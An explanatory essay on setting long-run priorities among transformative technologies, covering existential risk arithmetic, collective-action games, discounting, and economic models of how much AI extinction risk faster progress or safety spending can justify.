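# Setting long-run priorities among transformative technologies, and why collective efforts fall short

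## The question and the concepts it needs

A few technologies can change the course of a society for decades or longer. Nuclear weapons are the usual example. Synthetic biology, which builds organisms or parts of them from designed genetic sequences, and advanced artificial intelligence may be others. Governments, companies and foundations regularly decide which technologies to speed up, which to hold back and what protections to build. They usually judge these decisions by their results within a few years. Setting long-run priorities means judging them by their effects decades from now.

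Suppose a health ministry can pay for one of two projects. The first would bring an improved vaccine into clinics next year and protect a number of people that the ministry can estimate. The second is a network of laboratories that test sewage, hospital patients and air travellers for unfamiliar pathogens. The network would take years to build, and most of its benefit would come over the following thirty years, perhaps from catching a single outbreak early. If it works, a pandemic does not happen, and countries that paid nothing towards the network are about as safe as the one that paid.

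The ministry has to decide whether to aim for protection next year, the best position in thirty years, or some mixture of the two. It also has to decide how to choose, because nobody can run a trial of a pandemic that might come in 2055. Even if it gets both right, it still faces the question of why countries that would all be better off with the network so often fail to build it together.

### Terms for the long run

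A transformative technology is one whose effects on society are comparable to those of the industrial revolution, or which could cause a global catastrophe. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), a paper on competition between the United States and China over AI, defines "transformative AI" more narrowly, as AI that sets off a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Nuclear weapons would probably fail that narrower test, since they changed relations between states far more than they changed how people work, but they are included here because a nuclear war could cause a global catastrophe. Developing a transformative technology first does not necessarily bring power over rivals. Katzke and Futerman expect that rival states could keep rough military parity if AI spread through economies gradually, as industrial machinery did.

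Near-term development goals are targets that a programme can reach within years, such as growth, welfare, a product launch or a military capability. The long-run outcome is how things stand decades or more from now, including whether a lasting catastrophe has been avoided. The worst case is an existential catastrophe, an event that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of its potential. The *Macrostrategy Research Group* page of the Future of Humanity Institute, a former Oxford research centre, uses nearly the same definition. A disaster that killed a billion people would not qualify if civilisation recovered, but a tyranny that no one could ever overthrow might qualify even if nobody died in setting it up. Deciding what counts as humanity's potential requires a value judgement, so people who agree on all the facts can disagree about which outcomes are existential catastrophes.

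Many transformative technologies are also dual use. Katzke and Futerman use the term for technologies whose development has both military and civilian applications. In biology, it usually covers any knowledge or equipment that can be used both to protect and to harm. For example, a laboratory that can synthesise a viral gene for a vaccine has some of what it would need to make the virus. A funder therefore cannot simply back the good technologies and drop the bad ones, which is one reason some writers focus on the order in which technologies arrive (differential technology development).

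### How a small yearly risk accumulates

The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Take a rate of 0.2 percent a year, a number chosen for the arithmetic and not an estimate of any real danger. The chance of getting through one year is 0.998. The chance of getting through fifty is 0.998 multiplied by itself fifty times, about 0.905, so the chance of a catastrophe somewhere in those fifty years is

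1 − 0.998^50 ≈ 9.5 percent.

Adding up a 0.2 percent annual risk of catastrophe over fifty years gives 10 percent. This is slightly too high, because a catastrophe in year thirty counts only if none came before it. Over a century, the risk is about 18 percent.

If the detection network halves the rate, the annual risk falls by a tenth of a percentage point, which is too little to show up in any annual review of the health budget. Over fifty years, though, the chance of catastrophe drops from 9.5 to 4.9 percent. If a new technology changes the rate partway through, the same method applies, with a different survival chance for each year. The method suits a danger that builds up with length of exposure (a state risk) better than one that comes with a single transition (a step risk).

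The arithmetic is easy, but the rate is much harder to estimate. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), a history of the centre by one of its researchers, describes work by Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall that used fossil evidence to set an upper limit on the rate of human extinction from natural causes. They concluded that human-made dangers are probably larger. There is no long record of those dangers, and any record would be somewhat misleading because only survivors can consult it. Sandberg also describes a problem he analysed with Ord and Hillerbrand. When an expert puts a risk at one in a billion, the chance of a mistake in the theory, the model or the calculation can easily be higher than that, so a very small published figure may reflect the model more than the danger.

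### Effects on others, shared goods and stable outcomes

An externality is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on others, so the actor does not count it. Pollution is the standard harmful case. A beneficial case, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* entry, is a beekeeper whose bees pollinate the neighbour's orchard whether or not the neighbour buys honey. Lawsuits, regulation or lost customers can make companies count the harms they do. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) expect AI companies to spend too little on preventing harm to future generations, who cannot penalise a company today in any of these ways.

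A public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that nobody can stop others from using. National defence and street lighting meet both conditions. So does a published warning about a new pathogen, though the government that runs the detection network could keep its data secret or share them only with members. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that radio was a public good until digital technology allowed broadcasters to exclude people who had not paid. Whether pathogen surveillance is a public good likewise depends partly on how the government chooses to run it.

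The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* distinguishes cases where people must contribute a resource from cases where they must restrain an activity, such as polluting. The detection network needs contributions, while an agreement not to build a dangerous weapon needs restraint. A participant can break such an agreement in secret.

An equilibrium is an outcome in which no actor would gain by changing only its own choice. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the idea with two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would rather sit together than apart. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium, even though one friend would rather they both went to the other. An equilibrium is stable, but it can still be bad for everyone.

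### Two games that look alike

Two countries are each deciding whether to help pay for the detection network, which costs 150 and is worth 100 to each of them. If both pay, they split the cost and each comes out 25 ahead. If only one pays, it loses 50 while the other gets the full 100 for free. The numbers come from an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in which two neighbours consider funding a radio station. Country A's payoff is listed first in each cell.

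| | B pays | B does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| **A pays** | 25, 25 | −50, 100 |
| **A does not pay** | 100, −50 | 0, 0 |

If B pays, A gets 25 by paying and 100 by holding back. If B does not pay, A loses 50 by paying and nothing by holding back. A therefore does better by holding back whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both get nothing when they could have had 25 each. Any game with payoffs in this order is a prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) traces it to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, who had two colleagues play such a game a hundred times in early 1950. The name comes from a story by the mathematician Albert Tucker, in which a prosecutor offers each of two separated suspects freedom if he testifies and the other stays silent.

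In an assurance game, also called a stag hunt or trust dilemma, one payoff moves in the ranking, so that cooperating with a partner who cooperates is now better than taking advantage of that partner. Suppose two states can each develop a dangerous technology or refrain. The payoffs here come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of two hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone.

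| | B refrains | B develops |
|---|---|---|
| **A refrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A develops** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

If A expects B to refrain, A does best by refraining too, for a payoff of 4 instead of 3. If A expects B to develop, A should also develop. There are therefore two equilibria, one in which both refrain and one in which both develop. Each state prefers the first, but doubt about what the other will do keeps them from reaching it.

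Askell and colleagues give a rule that measures how much doubt is too much. Let p be the chance, in A's judgement, that B will cooperate. Write a for A's payoff when both cooperate, b when A cooperates alone, c when A defects alone and d when both defect. Cooperating pays if

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d.

With the assurance payoffs, this becomes 4p > 3, so A should refrain if it thinks B is more than 75 percent likely to refrain. If each thinks the other is only 50 percent likely to refrain, both will develop, although both would prefer that neither did. With the detection-network payoffs, the condition becomes −50 > 25p, which no probability satisfies. Trust doesn't help in this case, because the more confident A is that B will pay, the more A gains by letting B pay alone.

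The diagnosis matters because the two games need different remedies. In a prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs have to change. In the network example, a treaty that fined non-payers more than 75 would make paying the better choice whatever the other country did. Inspection alone would achieve nothing in a single round, since seeing the other country contribute gives a country no more reason to do so itself. In an assurance game, inspection can be enough. Katzke and Futerman stress that verification, the means by which each party checks that the other keeps the agreement, leaves the payoffs unchanged and works by removing the fear that drives defection. Verification doesn't have to be perfect, and the confidence it must provide depends on the payoffs. The original payoffs require A to be 75 percent confident in B, but if mutual restraint were worth 12 instead of 4, 25 percent would be enough. Cooperation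 is harder with more players. If one defector among ten spoils the result for everybody and each of the others is 95 percent reliable, the chance that all nine hold firm is about 63 percent, which is below the original 75 percent threshold.

Flood and Dresher's players did not settle into constant defection when they played the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. Askell and colleagues explain that repeated dealings help because fear of retaliation makes cheating less attractive and hope of reciprocity makes cooperation more attractive, until the payoffs resemble those of a stag hunt. This only works if there is another round, as there is in a trade dispute but may not be after an existential catastrophe.

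People often disagree about which game a real rivalry resembles. Katzke and Futerman hold that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks, is an assurance game, because the race itself would endanger whoever took part. Roussel and colleagues, in a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, find that the type of game depends largely on how bad the two states believe a loss of control would be, compared with the prize for winning. Accumulating risk can also create a dilemma where none existed. In the game behind *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two reckless players do better in each round than two careful ones, but they do worse over the whole race if the accumulated risk can exceed about 13 percent.

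Both games can end in a collective action failure, an outcome that the players produce together even though another attainable outcome would be better for every player, though not necessarily for anyone else. Askell and colleagues mention price wars, which sellers want to avoid but which benefit buyers. The people who will be alive in thirty years are not players in either game, so two governments could reach the best outcome available to them and still leave those people badly off.

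### Where the subject comes from

Technology assessment, the study of a new technology's consequences before it spreads, took shape in the United States in the 1960s around questions such as supersonic flight and pollution. Congress had its own office for it from 1974 to 1995. The economics of public goods draws on earlier work by John Stuart Mill, Knut Wicksell and others, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the modern definition of public goods to Paul Samuelson in 1954 and Richard Musgrave in 1959. The newest strand is macrostrategy, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes as the study of how present actions may affect humanity's distant future. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 to pursue such questions, but according to Sandberg, the word "macrostrategy" came into use there only in the later years before the institute closed in 2024.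 The careers organisation 80,000 Hours says in its guide *Macrostrategy research* that the field still has no agreed name, that its work increasingly concerns AI, and that probably only dozens of people work full time on the AI-related part. It also acknowledges that these researchers often cannot check their conclusions against reality.

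## Where near-term and long-run priorities diverge

The health ministry and its critics could agree on every forecast about the vaccine and the detection network and still rank the two projects differently. They might disagree about how much the pace of progress ultimately matters, how much weight to give later benefits, or which people to count. They might also rely on indicators that capture one project's results but not the other's.

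### Speed and direction

The usual argument for near-term goals is that technology, wealth and social reform have made lives longer and more comfortable, so faster progress should make them better still. In *On progress and prosperity*, Paul Christiano (2014) accepts this history but denies that it implies much about the very long run.

Better technology improves life when it arrives and makes the next technology easier to develop. Christiano thinks this explains why progress and welfare have risen together, but that the link must eventually break because growth has to level off. An economy growing at 2 percent a year would be about 10^86 times its present size after 10,000 years. The Milky Way has about 10^68 atoms, so each atom would have to produce far more than the entire world economy does now. Once growth has levelled off, people live equally well whether their ancestors reached that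 point in 2900 or 3000. Replacing the world of 1800 with the world of 1900 would have made the nineteenth century much more pleasant, but the same later events would have followed, a hundred years early.

The very long run then depends on whether civilisation reaches the plateau, and in what condition. Christiano thinks that people create almost all the dangers that could permanently alter human affairs, and that these dangers arrive with new technology. General progress therefore hastens the dangers about as much as it hastens the means of coping with them. He considers changing the relative rates at which people create and solve problems roughly ten times as important as speeding everything up. But he accepts that for people living over the next century, and perhaps the next five centuries, the ordinary case for progress is correct and even dominant.

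Some advocates of progress doubt that saturation is near. The Roots of Progress, a blog about the history of technology, points to long runs of exponential growth, such as in the number of transistors on a chip. But energy use per person, another of its examples, grew exponentially for a couple of centuries and then levelled off around 1970. Even a few centuries of steady growth is weak evidence about the next 10,000 years.

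Bostrom's 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste* reaches a similar ranking, even though it estimates enormous losses from delay. Stars burn whether or not anyone uses their energy. If a later civilisation could use that energy to support good lives, each second of delay loses about 100 trillion possible lives, by Bostrom's more cautious estimate. For a utilitarian who counts possible people, avoiding extinction still matters more than hurrying, because the stars will last for billions of years. A ten-year delay wastes a tiny fraction of the available energy, while extinction wastes all of it. If the usable period is a billion years, raising the chance of surviving to use it by one percentage point is worth ten million years of delay. Later writers often use "astronomical waste" for the loss from extinction itself, as EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* entry points out, but Bostrom coined it for the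 loss from delay.

The ten-million-year figure depends on humanity being fairly safe once it gets past the present dangers. If the hazard rate instead stayed at 0.2 percent a year permanently, humanity could expect about 500 more years, and one more percentage point of survival probability would be worth about five years.

### Four ways to change a trajectory

These arguments compare a delay with a risk, but actions can change the future in other ways. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, draws humanity's future as a curve showing how much value there is in each year. The total value is the area under the curve, which equals the average yearly value multiplied by the duration. Ord then describes four simple changes to the curve:

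- An advancement shifts it to the left, so that everything arrives a fixed time sooner.
- A speed-up compresses it, so that everything from now on happens a certain percentage faster.
- A gain raises it by a fixed amount in every year.
- An enhancement raises it by a fixed percentage in every year.

To compare them, suppose the world now produces 1 unit of value a year, rising steadily to 10 over the next thousand years and staying there until humanity ends, a million years from now. In the table below, N is the value per year now, E the value per year at the end, M the average value per year and T the duration. The last row adds a small improvement in the chance of surviving near-term dangers.

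| Change | Added value if the end date stays fixed | Result in this future |
|---|---|---|
| Advancement of one year | (E − N) × 1 | 9 |
| Speed-up of 1 percent | (E − M) × (1 − 1/1.01) × T | about 45 |
| Gain of 0.01 units a year | 0.01 × T | 10,000 |
| Enhancement of 1 percent | 0.01 × M × T | about 100,000 |
| Survival chance up by one part in a million | 0.000001 × M × T | about 10 |

Advancing all of civilisation by a year is worth about as much here as improving the odds of survival by one part in a million. Ord suggests that this advancement might take the equivalent of everyone alive working for a year, and he considers the improvement in survival much more achievable. If humanity lasted a billion years at the same plateau, the advancement would still be worth 9, but the improvement in survival would be worth about 10,000.

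The table assumes that humanity ends on a fixed date, as it would if the sun burned out. Progress might instead bring the end closer, for example by leading to a weapon that eventually destroys everyone. In that case, advancing progress by one year also brings the end forward by a year. The early year is lost and nothing replaces it, so the result is −1 instead of 9. A 1 percent speed-up loses about 99,000. In Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Ord compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps improving. He argues that the value of advancing progress depends on what will end humanity, which people who write about the subject rarely discuss, but he does not conclude that progress is bad. A more detailed model could also change the answer, and the economist Philip Trammell finds conditions under which acceleration lowers the total risk.

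Gains and enhancements have to be permanent, and few improvements are, so the table makes them look more promising than they are. A scientist who makes a discovery usually makes it only somewhat earlier than someone else would have. Ord notes that agriculture arose independently in at least five parts of the world, so its first inventors probably only brought it forward. He finds enhancements most plausible where a society is about to lock in its values, because an improvement made just beforehand could last. Survival is therefore only one long-run aim. William MacAskill, commenting on Ord's model in *Existential risk, and an alternative framework*, separates making the future longer from making it better while it lasts.

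### What discounting does

Economists usually convert later benefits into present ones with a discount rate. The standard way to build that rate is the Ramsey formula, after the philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey:

r = ρ + η × g.

Here r is the discount rate, g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and ρ (rho) is pure time preference, or how much less a benefit counts each year simply because it comes later. The parameter η (eta) measures how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer. When η is 1, an extra dollar does half as much good for someone who is twice as rich.

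A benefit worth 1,000 in fifty years has a present value of 1,000 divided by (1 + r)^50, where r is the annual discount rate. That is 608 at a rate of 1 percent, 372 at 2 percent and 87 at 5 percent. A project that produces this benefit and costs 200 today passes a cost-benefit test at 1 or 2 percent but fails at 5 percent.

The same discount rate can have very different justifications. Suppose consumption grows by 2 percent a year and η is 1. With no pure time preference, the rate is 2 percent and the benefit is worth 372 rather than 1,000 because its recipients will be about 2.7 times as rich. Adding a pure time preference of 3 percent raises the rate to 5 percent and cuts the value to 87, a further reduction unrelated to wealth.

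The growth term applies to money, so it is no reason to count a year of healthy life for less in 2075 than now. It also assumes that growth will continue, which is questionable when planning for a catastrophe. If consumption shrank by 1 percent a year and there were no pure time preference, the benefit of 1,000 would be worth about 1,650 today.

Pure time preference is harder to defend over long periods. At 1 percent a year, one death today counts as much as about 145 deaths in 500 years, and at 3 percent, as much as about 2.6 million. Ramsey rejected it, and Ord follows him, citing experiments in which people were roughly indifferent to when a benefit arrived if it went to someone else. A defender can answer that governments should respect the preferences people show when they save and borrow, or that money spent on the network could have earned a return elsewhere. The return matters when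 choosing between two uses of a budget, but it doesn't show that later people's welfare counts for less.

Some economists discount future benefits for the chance that nobody will be alive to receive them. Ord accepts that this chance matters but objects to treating it as a fixed rate, since a policy to reduce extinction risk is meant to lower it.

### Which people count

Someone who sets pure time preference at zero still has to decide whose welfare to count. The detection network would help people who will be alive in 2060 whatever happens, and nearly every moral view gives them some weight. By preventing extinction, it might also allow people to exist who otherwise never would. On a total view, which adds up the welfare of everyone who ever lives, the loss of those lives is most of what makes extinction bad. On many person-affecting views, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for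 somebody, and people who never exist are not worse off. Extinction is then bad mainly because of what it does to people already alive.

In *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley (2024) argue that the appeal to possible people would commit a democratic government to policies its voters would not accept. If these people never existing would be an overwhelming moral loss, then even a minuscule reduction in existential risk would justify extreme sacrifices now. A government acting on this premise might raise consumption taxes, cut pensions and medical care, and build sealed colonies whose residents train to restart civilisation.

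But their views may not be fixed. In a survey by Schubert, Caviola and Faber that Shulman and Thornley describe, 23 percent of respondents judged extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50 percent when the researchers prompted people to consider long-term consequences, and to 77 percent when they asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than life today. However, people who judge extinction uniquely bad in a survey may still be unwilling to pay higher taxes to prevent it.

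### What the indicators show

Even a government that wanted to serve the long run would have trouble telling whether it was succeeding, whereas a new vaccine produces doses, sales and a fall in recorded cases within a few years. Economic statistics also miss some large benefits that have already arrived. The economist John Cochrane (2016) remarks in *Gordon on Growth* that GDP measures steel per worker well but health and longer lives much more poorly. Lighting also barely registers in GDP because it is now thousands of times cheaper than when people relied on candles.

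The benefit of preventing a pandemic is even harder to see, because the economy continues as usual while the network's costs appear in the budget. Suppose the chance of a pandemic as bad as COVID-19 is 1 percent a year, and a programme cuts it to 0.8 percent. The chance of ten years without such a pandemic rises from 90.4 percent to 92.3 percent. A decade without one is therefore almost no evidence that the programme worked, and a pandemic in year six would be only weak evidence that it had failed. An official would have to judge the programme by intermediate results, such as how quickly the network detects a known virus in a test, and a minister facing an election may see little reward in that.

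### The case for putting the near term first

Faster economic growth might be the best way to help later generations. Noah Smith, in his newsletter Noahpinion, takes up this argument from the economist Tyler Cowen's *Stubborn Attachments*. World output has grown by about 2.68 percent a year since 1820, and Smith calculates that growth one percentage point slower would have left humanity only 37 percent as rich. That figure fits about one century of compounding. Over the full two centuries, the slower rate would have left the world about 14 percent as rich, which strengthens the argument. Over such a long period, a small change in the growth rate can outweigh almost any immediate sacrifice, provided the change lasts and growth has room to continue. These conditions make the argument much weaker for the periods Christiano has in mind. Smith also requires that growth preserve the natural environment,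 so he accepts that the kind of growth matters as well as the amount.

Prosperity also helps societies pursue other goals. Conversable Economist's *Is Progress Sustainable* (2026) argues that a society can deal with its problems more easily when it is sharing out growing resources than when one group's gain must be another's loss. Garicano, Holmström and Petit, quoted in Conversable Economist's *The EU and the Hard Lessons of Neglecting Growth* (2025), want the European Union to pursue prosperity as its single goal, partly because defence and climate policy depend on it. A rich country can afford a better detection network, but it may also develop dangerous biological capabilities sooner, and the historical record of rising welfare does not show which effect is larger. Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies existential risk, lists economic growth as a possible example of both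 developments that reduce risk and developments that increase it. Improving institutions is more likely to serve both near-term and long-run priorities. Christiano ranks better collective decision-making above most other productivity gains, so someone building a competent public health agency may be serving both sets of priorities.

A more radical objection is that nobody can tell what the distant effects of an action will be, a problem philosophers call cluelessness. Hilary Greaves's *Cluelessness* (2016) distinguishes a simple form from a complex one. In the simple form, there is no more reason to expect good unknown effects than bad ones, so they arguably cancel out in expectation. For example, helping a stranger across the road may change when he gets home, which children he has and what his descendants do, but there is no more reason to expect a tyrant among them than a great doctor.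 In the complex form, there are real reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. Saving children from malaria changes population, income and politics for generations, and each change could help or harm later people.

This objection weakens confidence in long-run plans, but it doesn't make near-term ones more certain, because malaria prevention has distant effects too. Someone can still rank malaria prevention first by counting only foreseeable effects, but that is a substantive moral position. Defenders of long-run work can reply that extinction is unusually easy to reason about because it is permanent, but they still have to concede that a particular programme may not reduce the risk. Shulman and Thornley, for example, recommend nuclear measures but acknowledge that experts disagree about their likely effects.

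Most effects may also fade. If a benefit shrinks by 1 percent a year, all its future years together are worth about 100 years at full strength, however long humanity lasts. Such fading would rule out astronomical value for most good deeds. Preventing an extinction is different because extinction is permanent, though the protection a programme provides may not last either, as when a detection network closes after twenty years.

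People in need now also have a claim that does not depend on long-run effects. Convergence Analysis says that bednets can be worth funding for the infant deaths they prevent, even if they do nothing about catastrophic risk. It adds that slowing a very slightly risky technology could be a mistake if the technology would greatly help people alive today. Christiano is similarly uneasy about slower growth because it would come at the expense of the present generation and its children. Ord's framework measures only value, and he says it does not address rights or rules that might forbid such a trade-off.

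### Where the rankings agree

Pandemic preparedness does well on both rankings. Shulman and Thornley defend it, along with measures on nuclear war and AI, using the cost-benefit analysis that US agencies apply to road safety and pollution. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Ord estimates the risk over the next hundred years at 10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for full-scale nuclear war. Shulman and Thornley combine these estimates into a total risk of at least 17 percent. Spread evenly over the century, this is about 1.85 percent per decade, which implies that the average American has about a 1 percent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years.

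They estimate that a package of protections would cost under $400 billion over the decade. It includes prototype vaccines, protective equipment, AI safety research and a Nucleic Acid Observatory, which would monitor waterways and wastewater much as the ministry's detection network would. They assume that the package cuts the risk of global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, so the package saves about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million per life, the low end of the US Department of Transportation's range, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Discounting that for ten years at a steep 7 percent leaves $646 billion. About $517 billion of this goes to Americans alive today, so the benefits exceed the cost even if future generations count for nothing.

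The weak point is the 0.1 percentage point reduction in risk, which Shulman and Thornley judge plausible but do not measure. The package breaks even at a reduction of about 0.06 points, so if the true risk were only 0.05 percent per decade, its costs would exceed its benefits even if it eliminated the risk.

The case for the pandemic measures depends less on such guesses, because pandemics on the scale of COVID-19 have occurred about once a century. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so cutting the yearly risk of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year. That is only slightly more than the pandemic items in the package cost, which is about $30 billion a year. However, the $16 trillion estimate assumed 625,000 American deaths, and the confirmed total later passed 1.2 million.

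The two rankings still differ on some projects. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century at about 5 percent but the chance of an existential catastrophe from one at about 0.1 percent. Preventing nuclear war therefore ranks higher as a way of saving lives soon than as a way of preventing extinction. But Shulman and Thornley claim that a policy based on cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk almost as much as a policy devoted to the far future, because the best measures would already be funded and further ones would add little. In their illustration, a dangerous pathogen has a 10 percent chance of spreading beyond a thousand people and, if it does, a 10 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe. Halving either chance cuts the overall risk from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, and then halving the other removes only another 0.25 percentage points. The protections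 overlap, but the second still does half as much good as the first, so their claim holds only if returns fall much faster than they do in this example.

Near-term and long-run priorities diverge most clearly over refuges, stocked shelters from which a small group could rebuild after a disaster. Refuges would save few of the people now alive, so they rank low when the goal is to save lives soon, but they might prevent a permanent collapse. Shulman and Thornley propose that governments fund them according to what citizens are willing to pay for the sake of future generations. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 each per year, the total would be $1.65 billion annually.

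## How much risk faster progress is worth

A government that spends money on preventing catastrophe usually takes the pace of progress as given, but it can also change that pace by funding a technology generously or holding it back. To decide which to do, it has to weigh higher incomes and better medicine against a chance of losing everything. Several economists have built models to compare the two. Their conclusions range from stopping at once to accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction, and most of the disagreement comes from a few assumptions.

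### When waiting lowers the total risk

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes state risks such as nuclear war, which build up over time, from step risks such as the creation of the first superintelligent AI. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) uses this distinction to work out when a delay makes humanity safer. Waiting gives researchers time to reduce the step risk, but it prolongs exposure to any state risks that a successful transition to superintelligence would have ended.

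Suppose that a transition made today carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, and that each year of safety work removes 5 percent of whatever risk is left. The first year of waiting then cuts the risk by 0.5 percentage points. Meanwhile, there is a background risk of 0.1 percent a year, which a successful transition would end. The total risk after waiting t years is

1 − 0.999^t × (1 − 0.1 × 0.95^t).

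Going ahead today carries a total risk of 10 percent, and waiting one year lowers it to 9.6 percent. Each further year helps less because there is less transition risk left to remove. After 32 years, the transition risk has fallen to just under 2 percent and the total risk is at its lowest, about 5.0 percent. Waiting longer raises the total, which reaches 5.6 percent by year fifty. If the background risk were 0.5 percent a year, waiting would lower the total risk for only two years.

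McAleese guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that research lowers this by about one percentage point a year. Natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes add only about 0.0001 percent a year, so they are no reason to hurry. Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics is higher, but still only about 0.03 percent a year. The case for waiting therefore depends on the guess of one percentage point a year, which McAleese calls very uncertain. A delay could also make the transition more dangerous, for example if a war broke out or if computing hardware piled up and AI then advanced abruptly.

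Only dangers that the transition to superintelligent AI would remove count against waiting. If the AI left the risk of nuclear war unchanged, humanity would face that risk whether the AI arrived early or late.

### How much danger prosperity can justify

The waiting example measures only survival. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023), an economist at Stanford, also considers the technology's benefits. Jones first imagines an AI that raises consumption by 10 percent a year, five times the usual American rate, but carries a 1 percent chance of extinction each year it runs.

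To compare the two, he needs the value of a year of life. In the United States, it is commonly valued at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. Running the AI for another year therefore costs 1 percent of six years' consumption, or 6 percent of one year's, and brings a gain of 10 percent. As people get richer, they care less about additional consumption and more about staying alive to enjoy what they have. Society should switch the AI off when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the cost then equals the gain.

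How soon that happens depends on η, the parameter in the Ramsey formula that measures how quickly extra money loses value. When η is 1, which economists call log utility, consumption has to grow 55-fold before a year of life is worth ten times as much. That takes 40 years, by which time the accumulated risk of extinction is 33 percent. When η is 2, an extra dollar does a quarter as much good for someone twice as rich, and society stops after four and a half years, with consumption up 57 percent and an accumulated risk of 4 percent. When η is 3, the risk is 2 percent.

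If the AI carries a 2 percent risk per year, the risk in the first year is equivalent to losing 12 percent of a year's consumption, while the gain is only 10 percent, so society should never switch it on. This holds for all three values of η. Jones says he made up both risk rates for illustration, so the model can't be used to determine which case applies.

In his second model, all the risk comes when AI is adopted. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. With AI, consumption either grows by 10 percent a year or becomes infinite immediately, and mortality may also fall by half. The table gives the highest risk of extinction that society should accept in each case.

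| η | 10 percent growth | 10 percent growth, half the mortality | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When η is 2 or 3, there is a limit to how good consumption can make a life. Growth of 10 percent approaches that limit quickly, so infinite consumption adds little more.

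Longer lives have no such ceiling. Extinction and ordinary death both take years of life from people, so a fall in one can offset a rise in the other. Halving mortality in the model doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. This accounts for most of the 29 percent in the table. With η at 2 and no additional growth, the same equations give an acceptable risk of about 26 percent.

Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. With infinite consumption and η at 2, Jones finds that less discounting lowers it from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if mortality stays the same, but raises it from 30.4 to 91.2 percent if mortality halves. The increase comes from population growth, since Jones holds the birth rate constant and lower mortality therefore makes the population grow faster permanently. After allowing for this growth, the model discounts the future at 0.55 percent a year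 without AI and 0.05 percent with it. A constant yearly benefit is then worth about 180 times its annual value without AI and 2,000 times with it, so a one-in-eleven chance of the larger total is about as good as the smaller one for certain. In a simpler example, where the number of births is fixed and lives double in length, Jones finds an acceptable risk of 50 percent.

These figures depend on treating a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people would consider extinction worse, which would lower the acceptable risk. His model also leaves out the option of waiting until the AI is safer, and it assumes that nothing else would have halved mortality in the meantime.

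The acceptable risk also depends on income. With η at 2, someone who consumes half the American average values a year of life at only two and a half times their annual consumption. That person should accept even the AI with a 2 percent annual risk, which the average American should refuse, although both would face the same extinction.

### Counting only people now alive

Counting only people now alive suggests a different answer to the waiting problem, because ordinary death is also a risk to them during any delay. If 1 percent of them die each year and the transition would halve that rate, each year of delay adds about 0.5 percentage points to their risk of death, on top of the 0.1 points of catastrophic risk. The first year of safety work reduces risk by only 0.5 points, so on average they would do best to go ahead at once. Minimising the chance of extinction still calls for a wait of 32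 years on the same numbers, because new generations replace those who die of ordinary causes.

People alive today would also disagree. Someone whose chance of dying this year is 0.1 percent loses only 0.05 points from a year's delay and should prefer to wait, while an eighty-year-old might reasonably want to hurry. If ordinary medicine could deliver much of the same improvement without the transition, they would all lose less by waiting.

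### What safety is worth buying

A society that has decided to build a dangerous technology can still pay to make it safer. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, takes the development of AI as given and calculates the best amount to spend on reducing the risk. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. Jones compares this with COVID-19, when Americans gave up about 4 percent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent.

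People may be willing to pay a great deal for safety even if spending can't provide it, so the model also needs an estimate of how much spending reduces the risk. In the baseline case, the risk of extinction is 1 percent, it arrives after ten years, and spending can remove at most half of it. Jones assumes that spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade, even if future generations are given no weight. By the model's formula, this would lower the risk to about 0.67 percent. If the initial risk were 0.5 percent, the best share would be 8.3 percent of GDP. When Jones draws the inputs at random from wide ranges, the best share averages more than 8 percent.

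He considers spending at least 1 percent of GDP justified in most cases. An article about the work (Stanford GSB, 2026) puts that at more than $310 billion a year for the United States. Shulman and Thornley's whole package would cost about $40 billion a year.

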